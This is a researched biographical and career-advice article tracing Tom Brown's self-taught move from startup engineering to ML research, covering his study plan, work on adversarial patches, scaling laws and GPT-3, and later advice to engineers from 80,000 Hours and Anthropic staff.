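# Tom Brown's self-taught move from software engineering to AI research, and whether others can follow it

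## From startup engineer to six months of self-study, 2014 to 2016

Tom Brown is a software engineer and one of the seven founders of Anthropic, which develops the Claude family of artificial intelligence (AI) models. He has no PhD. After several years of building web startups, he spent about six months teaching himself machine learning, then joined OpenAI, then a new research organisation, as one of its first 20 or so employees. He was first author of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the 2020 paper that introduced the language model GPT-3. The paper has more than 60,000 citations, according to NeuronFeed's *Tom Brown*. At Anthropic he is responsible for the computing power used for Claude.

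Interest in Brown's route into AI research has grown as Anthropic has grown. The Week's *Anthropic’s multibillionaire founders* (2026) described seven former OpenAI employees at the head of one of the world's most valuable companies. A year earlier, the startup accelerator Y Combinator interviewed Brown on its Lightcone Podcast. The notes to the episode, *Anthropic Co-founder* (2025), introduce him as a "self-taught engineer" who started from a B-minus in linear algebra. One of the hosts asked him exactly what he had studied, on behalf of software engineers in their twenties who hoped to become AI researchers.

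### Machine learning and the people who did it

Machine learning (ML) means building software that learns its behaviour from data instead of following hand-written rules. For example, it is very hard to write good rules for recognising cats in photographs. With ML, an engineer collects labelled photographs and lets the program find rules that fit them. Modern Descartes' *My Path to Machine Learning*, by an engineer who left a software job in 2016 to study the subject, describes the appeal as training a network on a million examples and having it "figure out a set of rules on its own".

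A neural network is a long formula built in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a table of adjustable weights W, adds a second list b, and passes the result through a simple non-linear function f, so its output is f(Wx + b). Training starts from random weights. The program compares the network's answers with the correct ones and expresses the error as a single number, L. For each weight w, it then calculates how L would change if w changed slightly, and moves w a small step in the direction that lowers L. The new weight is w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. The network learns by repeating this over a great many examples. Most of what Brown studied relates to some part of this procedure.

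Research laboratories usually divided the work between research scientists, who proposed ideas and decided which experiments were worth running, and research engineers, who built and ran the experiments and were usually hired for programming skill. The line was blurred at OpenAI. In *How I became a machine learning practitioner*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that a quarter of the team used mainly software skills, a quarter used mainly ML skills, and half used a mixture. Brockman had only software skills for his first three years there. He wrote that he felt "half blind", and that he sometimes attacked hard engineering problems that a slightly different learning method would have avoided. Engineers still did a large share of the work, which Brockman, in *It’s time to become an ML engineer*, said included coordinating large numbers of computers, building software frameworks and getting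 finished models to customers quickly.

A PhD was the usual way into the scientists' posts around 2015, because a doctorate gives several years of practice at questions nobody has answered. An undergraduate degree instead selects for remembering settled material and understanding it quickly, according to *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, an interview by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. It is less clear how strictly employers insisted on the doctorate. In *How to Get a Job in Deep Learning*, on the blog of the AI company Deepgram, Stephenson wrote that many people thought a PhD or long experience was necessary, but disagreed with them. *Stacked non-linearities*, a list of unusual AI careers on the MIT Media Lab's alumni site, has a separate heading for "Research without a PhD". Brown held the common view, and recalled thinking in 2014 that only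 a "top superstar" could be of any help.

### Brown's starting point

He already had relevant training. The Org's *Tom Brown* lists a Master of Engineering from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in computer science and in brain and cognitive sciences. Mathematics was his weak spot, though the only source for his well-known grade is his own memory. In the full Lightcone interview (machine-transcribed in InfoCaptor's *Anthropic Co-founder*), he added that it might have been a C-plus and that he should check.

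In the same interview, Brown described his startup years. In the summer of 2009, aged 21, he became the first employee of a company that two friends had founded to make software for teachers. He went back to university, then joined the mobile advertising company MoPub as its first engineer, where by his own account he was "really bad at programming". In early 2012 a college friend persuaded him to start Solid Stage, a company intended to make web software easier to deploy and run. A Y Combinator partner asked on the board, next to an angry face, what the two were actually going to build, but Y Combinator still funded them. Brown never found an answer that satisfied him and left halfway through.

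His next company was Grouper, which arranged drinks between two groups of three friends. The Org lists him as its co-founder and chief technology officer, but in the interview he called Michael Waxman the founder. Brown conducted all of its engineering interviews. In *How I made the switch to AI research*, an essay for the blog of the community where he later studied, he said he had helped grow a company, presumably Grouper, to thirty people. By 2014 the dating app Tinder had found a better way to deal with the fear of rejection, Grouper's revenue was falling, and Brown was still recruiting engineers for a vision he no longer shared. He left in June, burnt out.

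Besides programming practice, these years taught him to work out for himself what needed doing. At university, he said, people had given him tasks and he had done them, but a startup would die by default unless its founders decided what to do. He considered this the most valuable change of outlook he had been through. Studying for six months without an employer or exams requires much the same habit.

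### Why he switched

Brown got the idea of moving into AI from friends. According to the news agency IANS, he said a few of them had suggested that AI might reach human-level intelligence within their lifetimes, "so in the next 50 years". He thought this sounded far-fetched, but reasoned that if it did happen, it would be the most important event in human history. The industrial revolution had transformed society by changing what people could do with their bodies, but "the main thing is our minds", he said. Brown told the story on 2 September 2026 in a public conversation with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at a G20 meeting on innovation in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. The occasion was political. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reported Lutnick as saying that the administration trusted Anthropic again after months of clashes.

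The argument requires only a real chance of human-level AI, very large stakes, and some prospect that one more engineer could make a difference. Brown had little confidence in the last of these. In the Lightcone interview, he weighed his hope of making a difference against his grade in linear algebra and the option of joining another startup, work he had already had some success at. As he remembered it, his friends found the plan "weird and bad" and doubted that he would be any good at it. They thought AI safety, meaning work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, was about as urgent as overpopulation on Mars. He went back and forth for about six months.

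Before OpenAI existed, he was considering work at two laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain, and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit that worked on the theory of AI safety.

### What he studied, and how he paid for it

By the time Brown made up his mind, he had run out of money. He had spent the first three months after Grouper resting and building an art car, and he thought he would need six months of study to be useful to a research group and not "a drag on them". So he first took a three-month contract with Twitch, the video-streaming company, and saved enough to live on for six months. InfoCaptor's transcript has no mention of paid work during the study period, which Brown's essay describes as "focused work". Anyone who wants to copy the plan would need to plan for half a year without a salary, plus the time it takes to save for it.

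He did the work at South Park Commons, then a new space for people changing direction. Its founder, Ruchi Sanghvi, had been one of Facebook's earliest engineers and had since sold her own company. Brown mentions two other members, a maintainer of a popular open-source project who was learning to sell to large companies and an infrastructure engineer who was setting up a fund to invest in nuclear fusion. Brown blocked off three months to see whether he could make progress. Several other members were also curious about ML, so they worked through a curriculum of courses together and organised a reading group for research papers.

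Courses teach methods that already work, in a sensible order, and a shared curriculum adds a pace and somebody to ask. From papers, a newcomer learns how researchers argue, including what they compare a new method with, which results are convincing, and what remains unexplained. Brown put more weight on morale. Among other novices he could set aside his "armor of expertise", and he wrote that everything became much easier once he had got over the fear.

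In the essay, he singled out CS231n, Stanford's class on convolutional neural networks for recognising images. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel. In an ordinary network, every unit in the first layer needs a separate weight for each of those numbers. A convolutional network instead slides small filters across the whole image, so that it can detect an edge or a patch of fur wherever it appears. A filter that covers three by three pixels has 27 weights plus one constant. Later layers combine these patterns into larger ones. A student who builds one of these networks has to deal with every step of the training procedure. Brown recalled that all the courses taught image classification at the time. AlexNet, a convolutional network, had won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012.

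He also took a machine learning course, which he did not name, from Coursera, a company that offers university courses online. Introductory machine learning courses usually begin with simple methods, such as fitting a line to data, and have students practice testing a program on examples that were not used to train it.

For practice he tried Kaggle, a website that hosts ML competitions. Contestants receive data, build a model, and get a score based on how well it predicts answers the organisers have withheld. A model that has only memorised its examples scores badly, and the contestant finds out at once. Warden (2016), in *How to break into machine learning*, recommended the site to engineers whose jobs gave them no chance to do ML. He advised them to reproduce a few of the solutions that past contestants describe in the forums, then enter a similar contest and vary the options. He also warned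 them not to expect much theory from it, because he considered most of the field "the software equivalent of banging on the side of the TV set".

Brown studied the theory from books. One was Sheldon Axler's *Linear Algebra Done Right*, a university text that teaches the subject through proofs about vector spaces and the maps between them, with little emphasis on calculation. Brown had done poorly in linear algebra, which is where the expression Wx comes from. He also had a statistics textbook. Statistics covers what a given measure of error assumes about the data and how to tell a real improvement from luck.

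The last item was a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many multiplications at once and so trains a network far faster than an ordinary processor. Brown said he bought one with credits that Y Combinator gives its alumni. He also said he connected to it over SSH, a program for logging in to a distant computer, which suggests he was renting a machine in a data centre. Either way, he got some practice running training jobs remotely, which research engineers do daily on a larger scale.

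Brown had some guidance towards the end of his self-study. When OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, he wrote to Brockman, whom he knew through Grouper. Brockman introduced him to Pieter Abbeel, a professor at Berkeley, who helped him put together a short course.

Brown listed this 2015 plan for the Lightcone hosts ten years later and said he did not think it was the right one for people now.

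### Where his accounts differ

Brown has told the story at least three times, and the versions do not quite match. The essay is probably the oldest, since it mentions neither GPT-3 nor Anthropic. In it he wrote that he spent eight years on web startups after graduating from MIT, but the dates he gave in the interview allow for about five, from the summer of 2009 to June 2014, with a return to university in between.

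The two accounts also differ on how long he planned to study. In the essay, he set aside three months as a trial and had a position at OpenAI after six months of work. In the interview, he had decided on six months from the start and earned enough money to cover them. Both may be true if he meant to review his progress after three months, but the essay makes the commitment look smaller than it was, since he had already worked for three months to afford it.

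Most of the essay is about South Park Commons, but Brown doesn't mention it when he describes his study in the interview, where he worked through a list by himself. In the 2026 talk, the whole period is just "kind of self study". The essay appeared on the community's own blog and advertised its next series of talks, which is a reason to discount some of the praise. But the curriculum and the reading group are described specifically enough to believe, and Brown could naturally have left them out ten years later, when speaking to an audience interested in his own success. He was self-taught in the sense that he had no degree in the subject and no supervisor, but he did study alongside other people.

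Accounts differ on when Brown began studying AI. IANS reported that he started in 2014, about a year before OpenAI was founded. In the essay, he still found the first steps daunting in 2015, and in the interview he dated his study plan to that year. The intervals he gave also point to 2015. Three months of rest after June 2014, six of hesitation and three at Twitch lead to the middle of 2015, or to the spring if some of the hesitation fell within the rest. The 2014 date then fits the conversation with his friends and perhaps some early reading. He also told the Lightcone hosts that he joined OpenAI about a year after leaving Grouper, which cannot be right because OpenAI did not exist in June 2015. Six months of study from the middle of 2015 would have ended around when OpenAI was announced in December, and he was still preparing, with Abbeel's help, in the first weeks of 2016.

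## Getting hired at OpenAI and becoming first author of GPT-3, 2016 to 2021

Brown's way into OpenAI was through Greg Brockman, whom he knew from Grouper. Brockman had been one of the service's keenest customers while he worked at the payments company Stripe. According to InfoCaptor's transcript of the Lightcone interview, Brockman spent about a year asking in Stripe's office chat which colleagues would join him on a Grouper evening, and he and Brown became close. So when Brockman co-founded OpenAI, Brown could write to him directly.

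In his message, Brown admitted to the B-minus in linear algebra and said he knew some engineering and had done "a bit of distributed systems work", meaning software that runs across many computers. He offered to mop floors if needed. Brockman replied that few people knew both machine learning and distributed systems, and encouraged him to become one of them. Brown then checked in about once a month with either Brockman or Abbeel (the transcript is ambiguous). After a couple of months, OpenAI had a job for him. It wanted AI systems to play the strategy game StarCraft and needed someone to connect them to the game.

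The connecting software is called an environment. Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act, scoring the results, and making high-scoring actions more likely. To learn a game this way, the program has to read the state of the game, send moves and receive scores many thousands of times. Brockman did the same job for another game, Dota, without access to its source code. Before any machine learning could begin, he had to break out of the restrictions on the game's scripting language, control the game from a separate program and export its whole state bit by bit.

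Brown recalled doing no machine learning for roughly his first nine months at OpenAI, and IANS quoted him as saying he joined "to do engineering work". His six months of study therefore had little to do with his first tasks. The study may still have helped him get the job, since Brockman had told him the combination of skills was rare. But he also had useful experience and was friends with one of the founders, and OpenAI had fewer than about 20 employees at the time. It is hard to tell which of these mattered most.

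### The first research papers

By June 2017, little more than a year after he joined, Brown was third of six authors on a research paper about AI safety. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to train programs on goals that are easy to recognise but hard to write down as a score. The researchers showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which behaviour was better. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict the answers. If it gives the two clips total rewards R₁ and R₂, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂), so a lead of one point means a 73% chance. A second network learned to maximise the predicted reward, while people continued to compare new clips of its behaviour.

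With this method, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human judgments. People needed to judge less than 1% of the program's interactions with its surroundings. AI companies later used the same basic method to train chatbots.

The other authors gave addresses at OpenAI or DeepMind, but Brown gave a private address and no employer, so he may have been between jobs. In the interview he said that he worked at OpenAI for a year, left for a year at Google Brain, and then came back. Google's publications confirm that he worked at Google Brain. He was using a Google address by December 2017, and in September 2018 he and Olsson signed *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) as research engineers at Google Brain. If he left OpenAI in the spring of 2017, he either started at Google some months later or stayed there longer than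 a year.

At Google he worked on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a machine learning system fail. Most earlier attacks changed every pixel of a picture by an amount too small to see. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues instead made a conspicuous sticker that could go anywhere in the scene. Their program adjusts the sticker's colours, rather than the network's weights as in ordinary training, to make the network more confident of a chosen wrong answer. At each step it pastes the sticker onto different photographs at random positions, sizes and angles, so that the result does not depend on any one background.

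The team printed a sticker designed to make image classifiers detect a toaster, and put it on a table next to a banana. A classifier that had labeled the scene a banana with 97% confidence now labeled it a toaster with 99% confidence. Pasting in a picture of a real toaster worked much less well. Outside the laboratory, the sticker fooled a third-party phone app only when it filled a large part of the picture.

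Brown was first of the five authors and shared equal credit with Dandelion Mané. He was also first of six authors on a follow-up. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with a large prize pool, in which defenders would submit models and attackers could try to fool them without having to keep their changes small. About three years after he started studying, Brown was publishing as first author at one of the two laboratories he had hoped to join, while his job title was still research engineer.

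### Scaling laws

Brown returned to OpenAI sometime after September 2018. He saw a result there that he said convinced him to shift all his work to making models larger.

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. Its loss measures how wrong the predictions are. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained many models, ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve as the models got larger. With enough data, a model with N parameters has a loss of about (N_c/N)^0.076, where N_c is a constant that depends on how the text is divided into tokens. Doubling the number of parameters therefore cuts the loss by about 5%. This rule held across six orders of magnitude in model size, so researchers could estimate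 the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it.

They found a similar rule for computing power and worked out how best to use it. The ideal model size grew in proportion to computing power raised to the power 0.73. Someone with ten times as much computing power should therefore train a model about five times larger and use most of the rest to process more text at each step.

Brown remembered a "very straight line" over 12 orders of magnitude. The published trends were shorter, covering about eight orders of magnitude for computing power, but still unusually long. In his 2026 conversation with Lutnick, reported by IANS, he said the work made him and his colleagues confident that progress would continue, and cut their estimate of the time to human-level AI from around 50 years to under ten. He said this confidence led to the founding of Anthropic.

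He was fourth of ten authors. Kaplan and McCandlish led the research, while Brown and three others wrote an optimised version of the Transformer, the type of network used in the experiments. Their contribution was engineering, but the study required training a great many models, and faster code makes that affordable.

Brown said that researchers at the time were angry about the emphasis on scale, which they considered inelegant brute force. The finding that a known design improved simply by being made larger was good for engineers with his background, because the people who could build larger models became central to research.

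### What the first author of GPT-3 did

GPT-3 was a test of that idea. It had nearly the same design as its predecessor, GPT-2, but 175 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) studied whether a model of this size could pick up a task from instructions and a few examples in its input, with no further training. Earlier systems usually needed thousands of labelled examples for each new task.

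GPT-3 could often do a task after seeing some worked examples. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage, it got 86.4% right this way, 18 percentage points above the previous record. It did badly on ANLI, a set of hard questions about whether one statement follows from another, scoring between 34% and 40% when guessing would give about 33%. Brown said in July 2020 that the model was "surprisingly capable, but still has many weaknesses".

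The paper has 31 authors. Brown's name comes first, but a note gives equal credit to the first four, who also include Ben Mann, Nick Ryder and Melanie Subbiah. A statement at the end lists who did what, and Brown appears in four of its entries:

- He and six others implemented the large models, the training infrastructure and the methods for splitting a model across chips.
- He ran the pre-training experiments with Dario Amodei, Mann and Ryder. Pre-training is the main stage, in which the model learns from general text.
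- He was one of eight people who built the test tasks and the software for running them.
- He was one of ten who wrote the paper.

The central ideas came from other people. Kaplan and McCandlish predicted that a giant model would keep improving, Alec Radford first showed that language models could learn from examples in their input, and Amodei "designed and led the research". Mann has five entries in the paper's list of contributions and Brown has four, so the order of names is a poor guide to how much each of the four did. Brown and colleagues credited seven people with the infrastructure and another six with optimising the computer clusters. One of the Lightcone hosts was therefore too generous, at least about the infrastructure as a whole, in calling Brown "the one engineer" behind OpenAI's move from TPUs, Google's own AI chips, to GPUs for GPT-3.

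### Why a large model is a distributed-systems problem

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia V100 GPUs, which had at most 32 gigabytes of memory each. At two bytes per parameter, the model's weights alone take up 350 gigabytes, enough to fill eleven of these chips. Training also requires storing the direction in which to move each weight, and Adam, the training method used for GPT-3, keeps two running averages per weight. If each of these values also takes two bytes, the total is 1.4 terabytes, which would fill 44 chips, not counting intermediate results.

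A single V100 would also have been too slow. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, according to the rule of thumb in the scaling laws paper. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. One V100 running constantly at its top speed of about 125 trillion operations a second would have needed 80 years.

The team therefore had to divide the model among many chips. They split GPT-3's 96 layers among groups of chips, with each group passing its results to the group that held the next layers. Each layer has about 1.8 billion weights, so the team also split the individual multiplications. To compute Wx, for example, one chip can multiply x by the top half of the table W while another multiplies it by the bottom half. The chips then have to combine their results before the next step.

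All these chips must work in sync. A chip cannot start on layer 50 until it has the output of layer 49, and every part of the model must finish one batch of text before the weights change for the next. One slow machine can hold up the others, and a broken connection can stop the run. Moving numbers between machines also takes much longer than moving them within one, so the engineers have to plan which numbers each chip holds.

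These constraints even influenced the shape of the network. Kaplan and colleagues had found that, for a given number of parameters, a model's loss depended little on whether it was deep and narrow or shallow and wide. The GPT-3 team could therefore choose the dimensions that spread the work most evenly across its GPUs. When OpenAI gave outside developers access to the model in June 2020, Brown wrote on Twitter that training it had involved "a bunch of gnarly distributed system problems", which he loved but called an acquired taste.

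### Slow feedback and silent errors

Brown had described the everyday difficulties of this work a year earlier, in July 2019. Brockman had just published his essay on learning machine learning, and Brown replied in a series of posts, which survive on a mirror of his Twitter account. He called ML engineering "a long slog even for legendary hackers" and gave two main reasons. Programmers normally find out within seconds whether a change works, but in ML it can take minutes or days. ML errors are also often silent, so the program keeps running but produces worse results without warning.

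One of his examples was numbers arranged in the wrong shape. Suppose a program stores a network's 100 predictions as a column and the 100 correct answers as a row, and the engineer subtracts one from the other to find the errors. Common ML software raises no error. It stretches both lists to fit, a feature called broadcasting, and returns a table of 10,000 differences, one for each pairing of a prediction with an answer. The average squared error looks normal and even falls during training. But the best the network can do is predict the overall average every time, so it learns nothing useful about individual examples. An engineer could easily spend days blaming the data or the design of the network. Brown advised programmers to add a line that checks the shape and stops the program if it is wrong.

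He also suggested quickly testing, before any long run, whether the model could memorise a single small batch of examples. If it can't, something is broken. He then recommended starting from a model that already works, making one tiny change at a time, and checking the results on a task that takes about a minute to train. He would run the full training only after about five such changes. Brockman had learned the same lesson while working on Dota, where he kept finding small bugs that had been corrupting his results all along.

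A silent error affected GPT-3 itself. The team had written a filter to remove passages from the training text that also appeared in the tests, because a model trained on the questions may score too well. A bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books. By the time the team found it, retraining would have cost too much, so they measured the overlap instead and left out several tests that the training text contained almost in full.

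### Anthropic and the question of what to call him

Brown was in the group that left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021. In the first year, he worked mainly on building the infrastructure to train a model and getting the computing power to run it. He also did administrative chores, such as setting up an account for the company's expenses. About 25 people from OpenAI joined within a few months, so much of the team already knew how to work together.

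Brown is now Anthropic's Chief Compute Officer. The company uses Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Brown told the Lightcone hosts that this gives the company more capacity and lets it match chips to jobs, but also divides its performance engineers among three platforms and means writing much more software. In April, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of TPU capacity, starting in 2027. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The same month, Anthropic said a deal with Amazon would provide nearly one more gigawatt by the end of the year.

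"ML researcher" is a fair description of Brown between 2017 and 2020. He was first or joint first author of three papers in that time, and he shared the leading credit for the new kind of attack in *Adversarial Patch*. The description fits the years before and after less well, because he started at OpenAI as a software engineer and most of what he has said about his work since 2021 concerns infrastructure and chip supply. Even on GPT-3, his best-known research, much of his part was engineering on a project that Amodei directed. "Research engineer", the title he used at Google, covers more of his career, although it understates his role as an executive who oversees computing on this scale.

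Brown described the work in similar terms when recruiting in April 2022, after Anthropic had raised $580 million. He wrote that the company was looking for more efficient ways to "turn raw compute into useful safety research" and asked to hear from great software engineers who wanted to build big machines.

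## How the route was recommended to engineers, 2018 to 2023

While Brown was at Google Brain, his colleague Catherine Olsson, who had announced the adversarial examples contest with him in September 2018, wrote a guide for engineers who wanted to make a similar move. She published it that November with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives free career advice to people who want to do good. The organisation ranks AI among the world's most pressing problems and wanted more people to work on making it safe.

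### Olsson's guide

80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018) covers two kinds of job. Some safety teams wanted software engineers, who did not always need ML experience. Others wanted research engineers who had already built working ML algorithms. Olsson listed the same requirements for both: a degree in computer science or another technical subject (or comparable experience), enough programming skill to pass a Google interview, an interest in AI safety, and usually a willingness to move to London or the San Francisco Bay Area. The guide was for people who could already program well, as Brown could in 2015.

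Olsson advised engineers with no ML experience to start with an online course, spending a few hours a week on it if they had a job. She suggested they also ask their manager for a fifth of their working time to try ML on an existing project. The main stage, after the basics, was implementing and debugging known algorithms, which she expected to take at least 200 hours of focused work. She based this figure on the experience of people who had made the move, and warned that those with less background would probably need longer.

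Olsson advised engineers at this stage to choose one subfield that the target laboratory worked on, read a few dozen of its key papers, and reimplement a few of the algorithms in them by writing working programs from the published descriptions. They didn't yet have to invent anything, keep up with the latest papers or work on safety. The guide accompanied *PhD or programming?* (2018), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast by Robert Wiblin and Keiran Harris, in which Wiblin interviewed Olsson about moving into ML engineering. She told listeners to aim to get one specific algorithm to play Atari games rather than to "learn reinforcement learning", because they would never know when they had finished the latter.

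Olsson also urged people to send their study plan to the team they hoped to join, since its manager could point out what the job did not require. In spring 2016, while preparing to leave a PhD in computational neuroscience, she had written to Greg Brockman, whom she knew slightly from MIT, to ask whether OpenAI had any jobs. Brown had written to him a few months earlier. OpenAI gave Olsson a trial task to do in her afternoons and evenings, and later hired her as a software engineer.

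### Daniel Ziegler's six weeks

The guide's worked example is Daniel Ziegler, who appeared on the podcast with Olsson. Ziegler had studied computer science at MIT, where he helped prove mathematically that a file system would never lose data. Stanford accepted him for a PhD in machine learning although he had hardly any experience in the field. He took leave after two weeks, partly because he had so much to catch up on and partly because he had no research plan of his own. In January 2018 he decided to become a research engineer and asked Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety team, what to learn. Amodei sent him a list of about 50 key papers in deep reinforcement learning and told him to read them and implement some.

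Ziegler and a housemate worked on this full time for about six weeks. They read 20 to 30 papers, spending about an hour and a half on each and another half hour discussing it. The papers took 40 to 60 hours in total, so most of their time went on programming.

Ziegler and his housemate implemented algorithms from two families. One was Q-learning, in which a program estimates Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation s. After each action, it receives a reward r and faces a new situation s′. Training then moves the estimate towards r + γ·max Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the estimated value of the best next action multiplied by a factor γ slightly below one. They built DQN, which makes these estimates with a neural network, and two refinements. Double DQN corrects a tendency to overestimate, and prioritised replay trains the network more often on actions whose value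 it estimated badly.

The other family, policy gradients, adjusts the program's choices more directly. In its basic form, an action becomes more likely if it turned out better than expected. They implemented A2C, PPO and DDPG from this family. PPO limits how far the program's behaviour can change in one update.

Each algorithm took between two and ten days. They tried it first on an easy task, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, and then on harder ones, such as the Atari game Breakout. Once a program partly worked, they looked for remaining bugs before adjusting any settings. They reread the code and tracked measures such as entropy, which is high when the program spreads its choices evenly and zero when it always does the same thing. If entropy falls too early, the program has stopped exploring.

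In their version of PPO the entropy kept collapsing, even though they had added a bonus for varied behaviour. Raising the bonus to its maximum changed nothing, so it could not be affecting the learning. After a week they found the cause, a function in TensorFlow, the ML library they were using, that failed to pass the training signal back through one of its inputs. Brown complained about this kind of silent error the following year.

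For the last improvements, they compared their code with OpenAI's public versions of the same algorithms. Small details in how those versions prepared the Atari images, such as converting them to greyscale and combining neighbouring frames, made more difference than the bugs they had fixed. The papers often left such details out, according to Olsson, who had learned more from reading other people's code.

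OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute both offered Ziegler a job. In May 2018 he became the first research engineer on OpenAI's safety team. The interview tested writing ML code and getting it to run, which was exactly what he had practised. Afterwards he wished he had spent a little more time on ML concepts and mathematics, and said on the podcast that he had "skated by" on many of the basics.

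### How the hours compare

At 40 hours a week, Ziegler's six weeks come to about 240 hours and Brown's six months to about 1,040, more than four times as many. At that rate, the guide's minimum of 200 hours would take five weeks.

The real gap was probably smaller. Ziegler said that he and his housemate worked 12 hours a day in some weeks. If he had kept that up six days a week throughout, he would have worked 432 hours. Nobody has published a count of Brown's hours. Olsson's 200 hours also exclude time spent learning the basics, while Brown's six months included introductory courses and textbooks. Ziegler could skip anything his interview was unlikely to test, but Brown started before OpenAI existed and had to guess what a lab might want.

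Ziegler's case is good evidence that a strong computer scientist could prepare for one particular interview in six weeks, but much weaker evidence that an ordinary web developer could. Ziegler expected most people to take longer, and didn't think many had tried. He called the advice from inside OpenAI "definitely essential". Brown, Olsson and Ziegler could all write to somebody senior there, but an engineer who writes to a stranger, as the guide recommends, may not get such a useful reply.

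### Brown's place in the advice

When Wiblin asked on the podcast what makes a good ML engineer, Olsson described Brown as "one of the more successful research engineers that I know". She pointed to his years at web startups, where the main thing is to try ideas quickly. She thought an engineer who could do that had a good chance in ML, even if their earlier work seemed unrelated. She said research code had to be clear and easy to change, and that testing it as thoroughly as a product mattered less.

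She gave listeners a reason to value startup experience but did not mention his six months of study or how he was hired. Elsewhere, 80,000 Hours has listed him as a co-author of papers and articles, such as in the notes to *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* and *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*. Its main examples of careers without a PhD have been Olsson, Ziegler and Chris Olah, a researcher who does not have an undergraduate degree either, as 80,000 Hours emphasised in an episode about his career.

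Wiblin also asked what share of software developers could make the switch. Olsson answered "most", and thought the main obstacle was finding time to retrain. But she attributed much of her own success to luck, because OpenAI happened to need people like her when she left her PhD. Wiblin acknowledged the risk of judging the route only by those who had succeeded on it, and asked for stories of failure. Ziegler knew of a couple of good software engineers who had done trials with OpenAI's safety team and found ML too painful to continue. Olsson more often saw people read widely without a specific job in mind and end up prepared for none. These examples don't show how many people tried and failed.

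### Jones's call for engineers

Three years later, Jones (2021), an Anthropic employee, argued in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* that some engineers could skip the retraining. Jones wrote that a shortage of engineers was limiting Anthropic's safety research, and that several other organisations felt the same.

The argument starts from GPT-3. Before it, people in AI safety could mostly only predict what might go wrong with powerful systems. GPT-3 was capable enough that it might already have some of the same problems, so they could now run experiments. These needed custom software with hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines of code, and few people in the field had worked on projects that large.

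Jones's test for engineers was whether they could write a new feature or fix a serious bug in a major ML library with a few weeks' work. Jones urged anyone who could to apply immediately, because the task closely resembled what Anthropic's engineers did all day. People also had to be easy to work with. Experience with distributed systems, or with reading ML papers, was welcome but optional. In a second part of the test, Jones asked for the engineer's thoughts on AI and the future. One reader objected that this would favour polished speakers, and Jones replied that engineers were only meant to try it on themselves.

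Many engineers expected to tidy up code while researchers had the interesting ideas. Jones answered that Anthropic made no firm distinction between the two jobs and pointed out, as one example, that the GPT-3 paper's first two authors, Brown and Ben Mann, "are both engineers".

The GPT-3 paper is good evidence that engineers could get leading credit for important research when the system was very hard to build. The first four authors shared equal credit, however, and Amodei led the work, so the paper does not show that engineers directed it. The paper is also weak support for applying without ML experience, because by the time of GPT-3 Brown had studied ML for six months and worked at AI laboratories for about four years.

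Jones had planned a companion article for engineers who could not yet pass the test, but found the subject much harder than expected, so the advice left out people with a background like Brown's. One self-taught programmer, who had dabbled in ML but worked only on websites, replied that four years of trying to get into ML or AI safety had been frustrating. Others could not move to where the jobs were, and Jones confirmed that Anthropic required people to work in person.

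### The reviews of 2022 and 2023

80,000 Hours took up Jones's argument within three months. In a forum post summarising the organisation's new career review, Hilton (2022) listed the need for an ML background among the "myths" about engineering jobs in AI safety. The full review, *Software engineering*, was more cautious, saying that moving into such a job without ML experience was easier than the organisation had previously thought. At the same time, 80,000 Hours added a note to Olsson's guide saying that the need for software engineers seemed even greater than in 2018.

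Hilton attributed the demand partly to the cost of experiments. A single experiment on a very large model could cost millions of dollars, so an engineer who made it slightly more efficient could save a great deal of money. Experienced engineers advised readers to specialise in distributed systems, numerical systems or security. Distributed systems was the skill Brown had offered OpenAI in 2015.

The review also repeated Jones's test, but changed "a serious bug" to "a bug" and dropped the question about the future of AI. Jones and several other engineers had commented on the draft, including Mann and Nova DasSarma, who worked on Anthropic's computing systems. So the review does not independently confirm what Jones wrote. Employers know best whom they would hire, but a company short of engineers also has a reason to encourage applications.

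Jason Clinton, a senior engineer at a large technology company, replied on the forum that an engineer who left such a job for a small organisation and returned two years later would lose about $2 million in lifetime earnings. Brown had no such salary to give up when he began studying. Hilton raised a different worry, that engineers who joined AI companies might speed up the technology and so increase the risks they wanted to reduce.

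The next review, 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, first published in June 2023, covered research careers as a whole. It distinguishes research leads, who propose projects and set a team's direction, from research contributors, who carry out the work. It advises strong software engineers to apply for contributor jobs in experimental research straight away, even without ML experience. But it says the "vast majority" of research leads have PhDs, and it considers a doctorate almost the default for anyone who wants to lead. Some large laboratories hardly separate the two roles, and contributors can also become leads. Brown, for example, was hired as an engineer and was publishing as a first author within two years.

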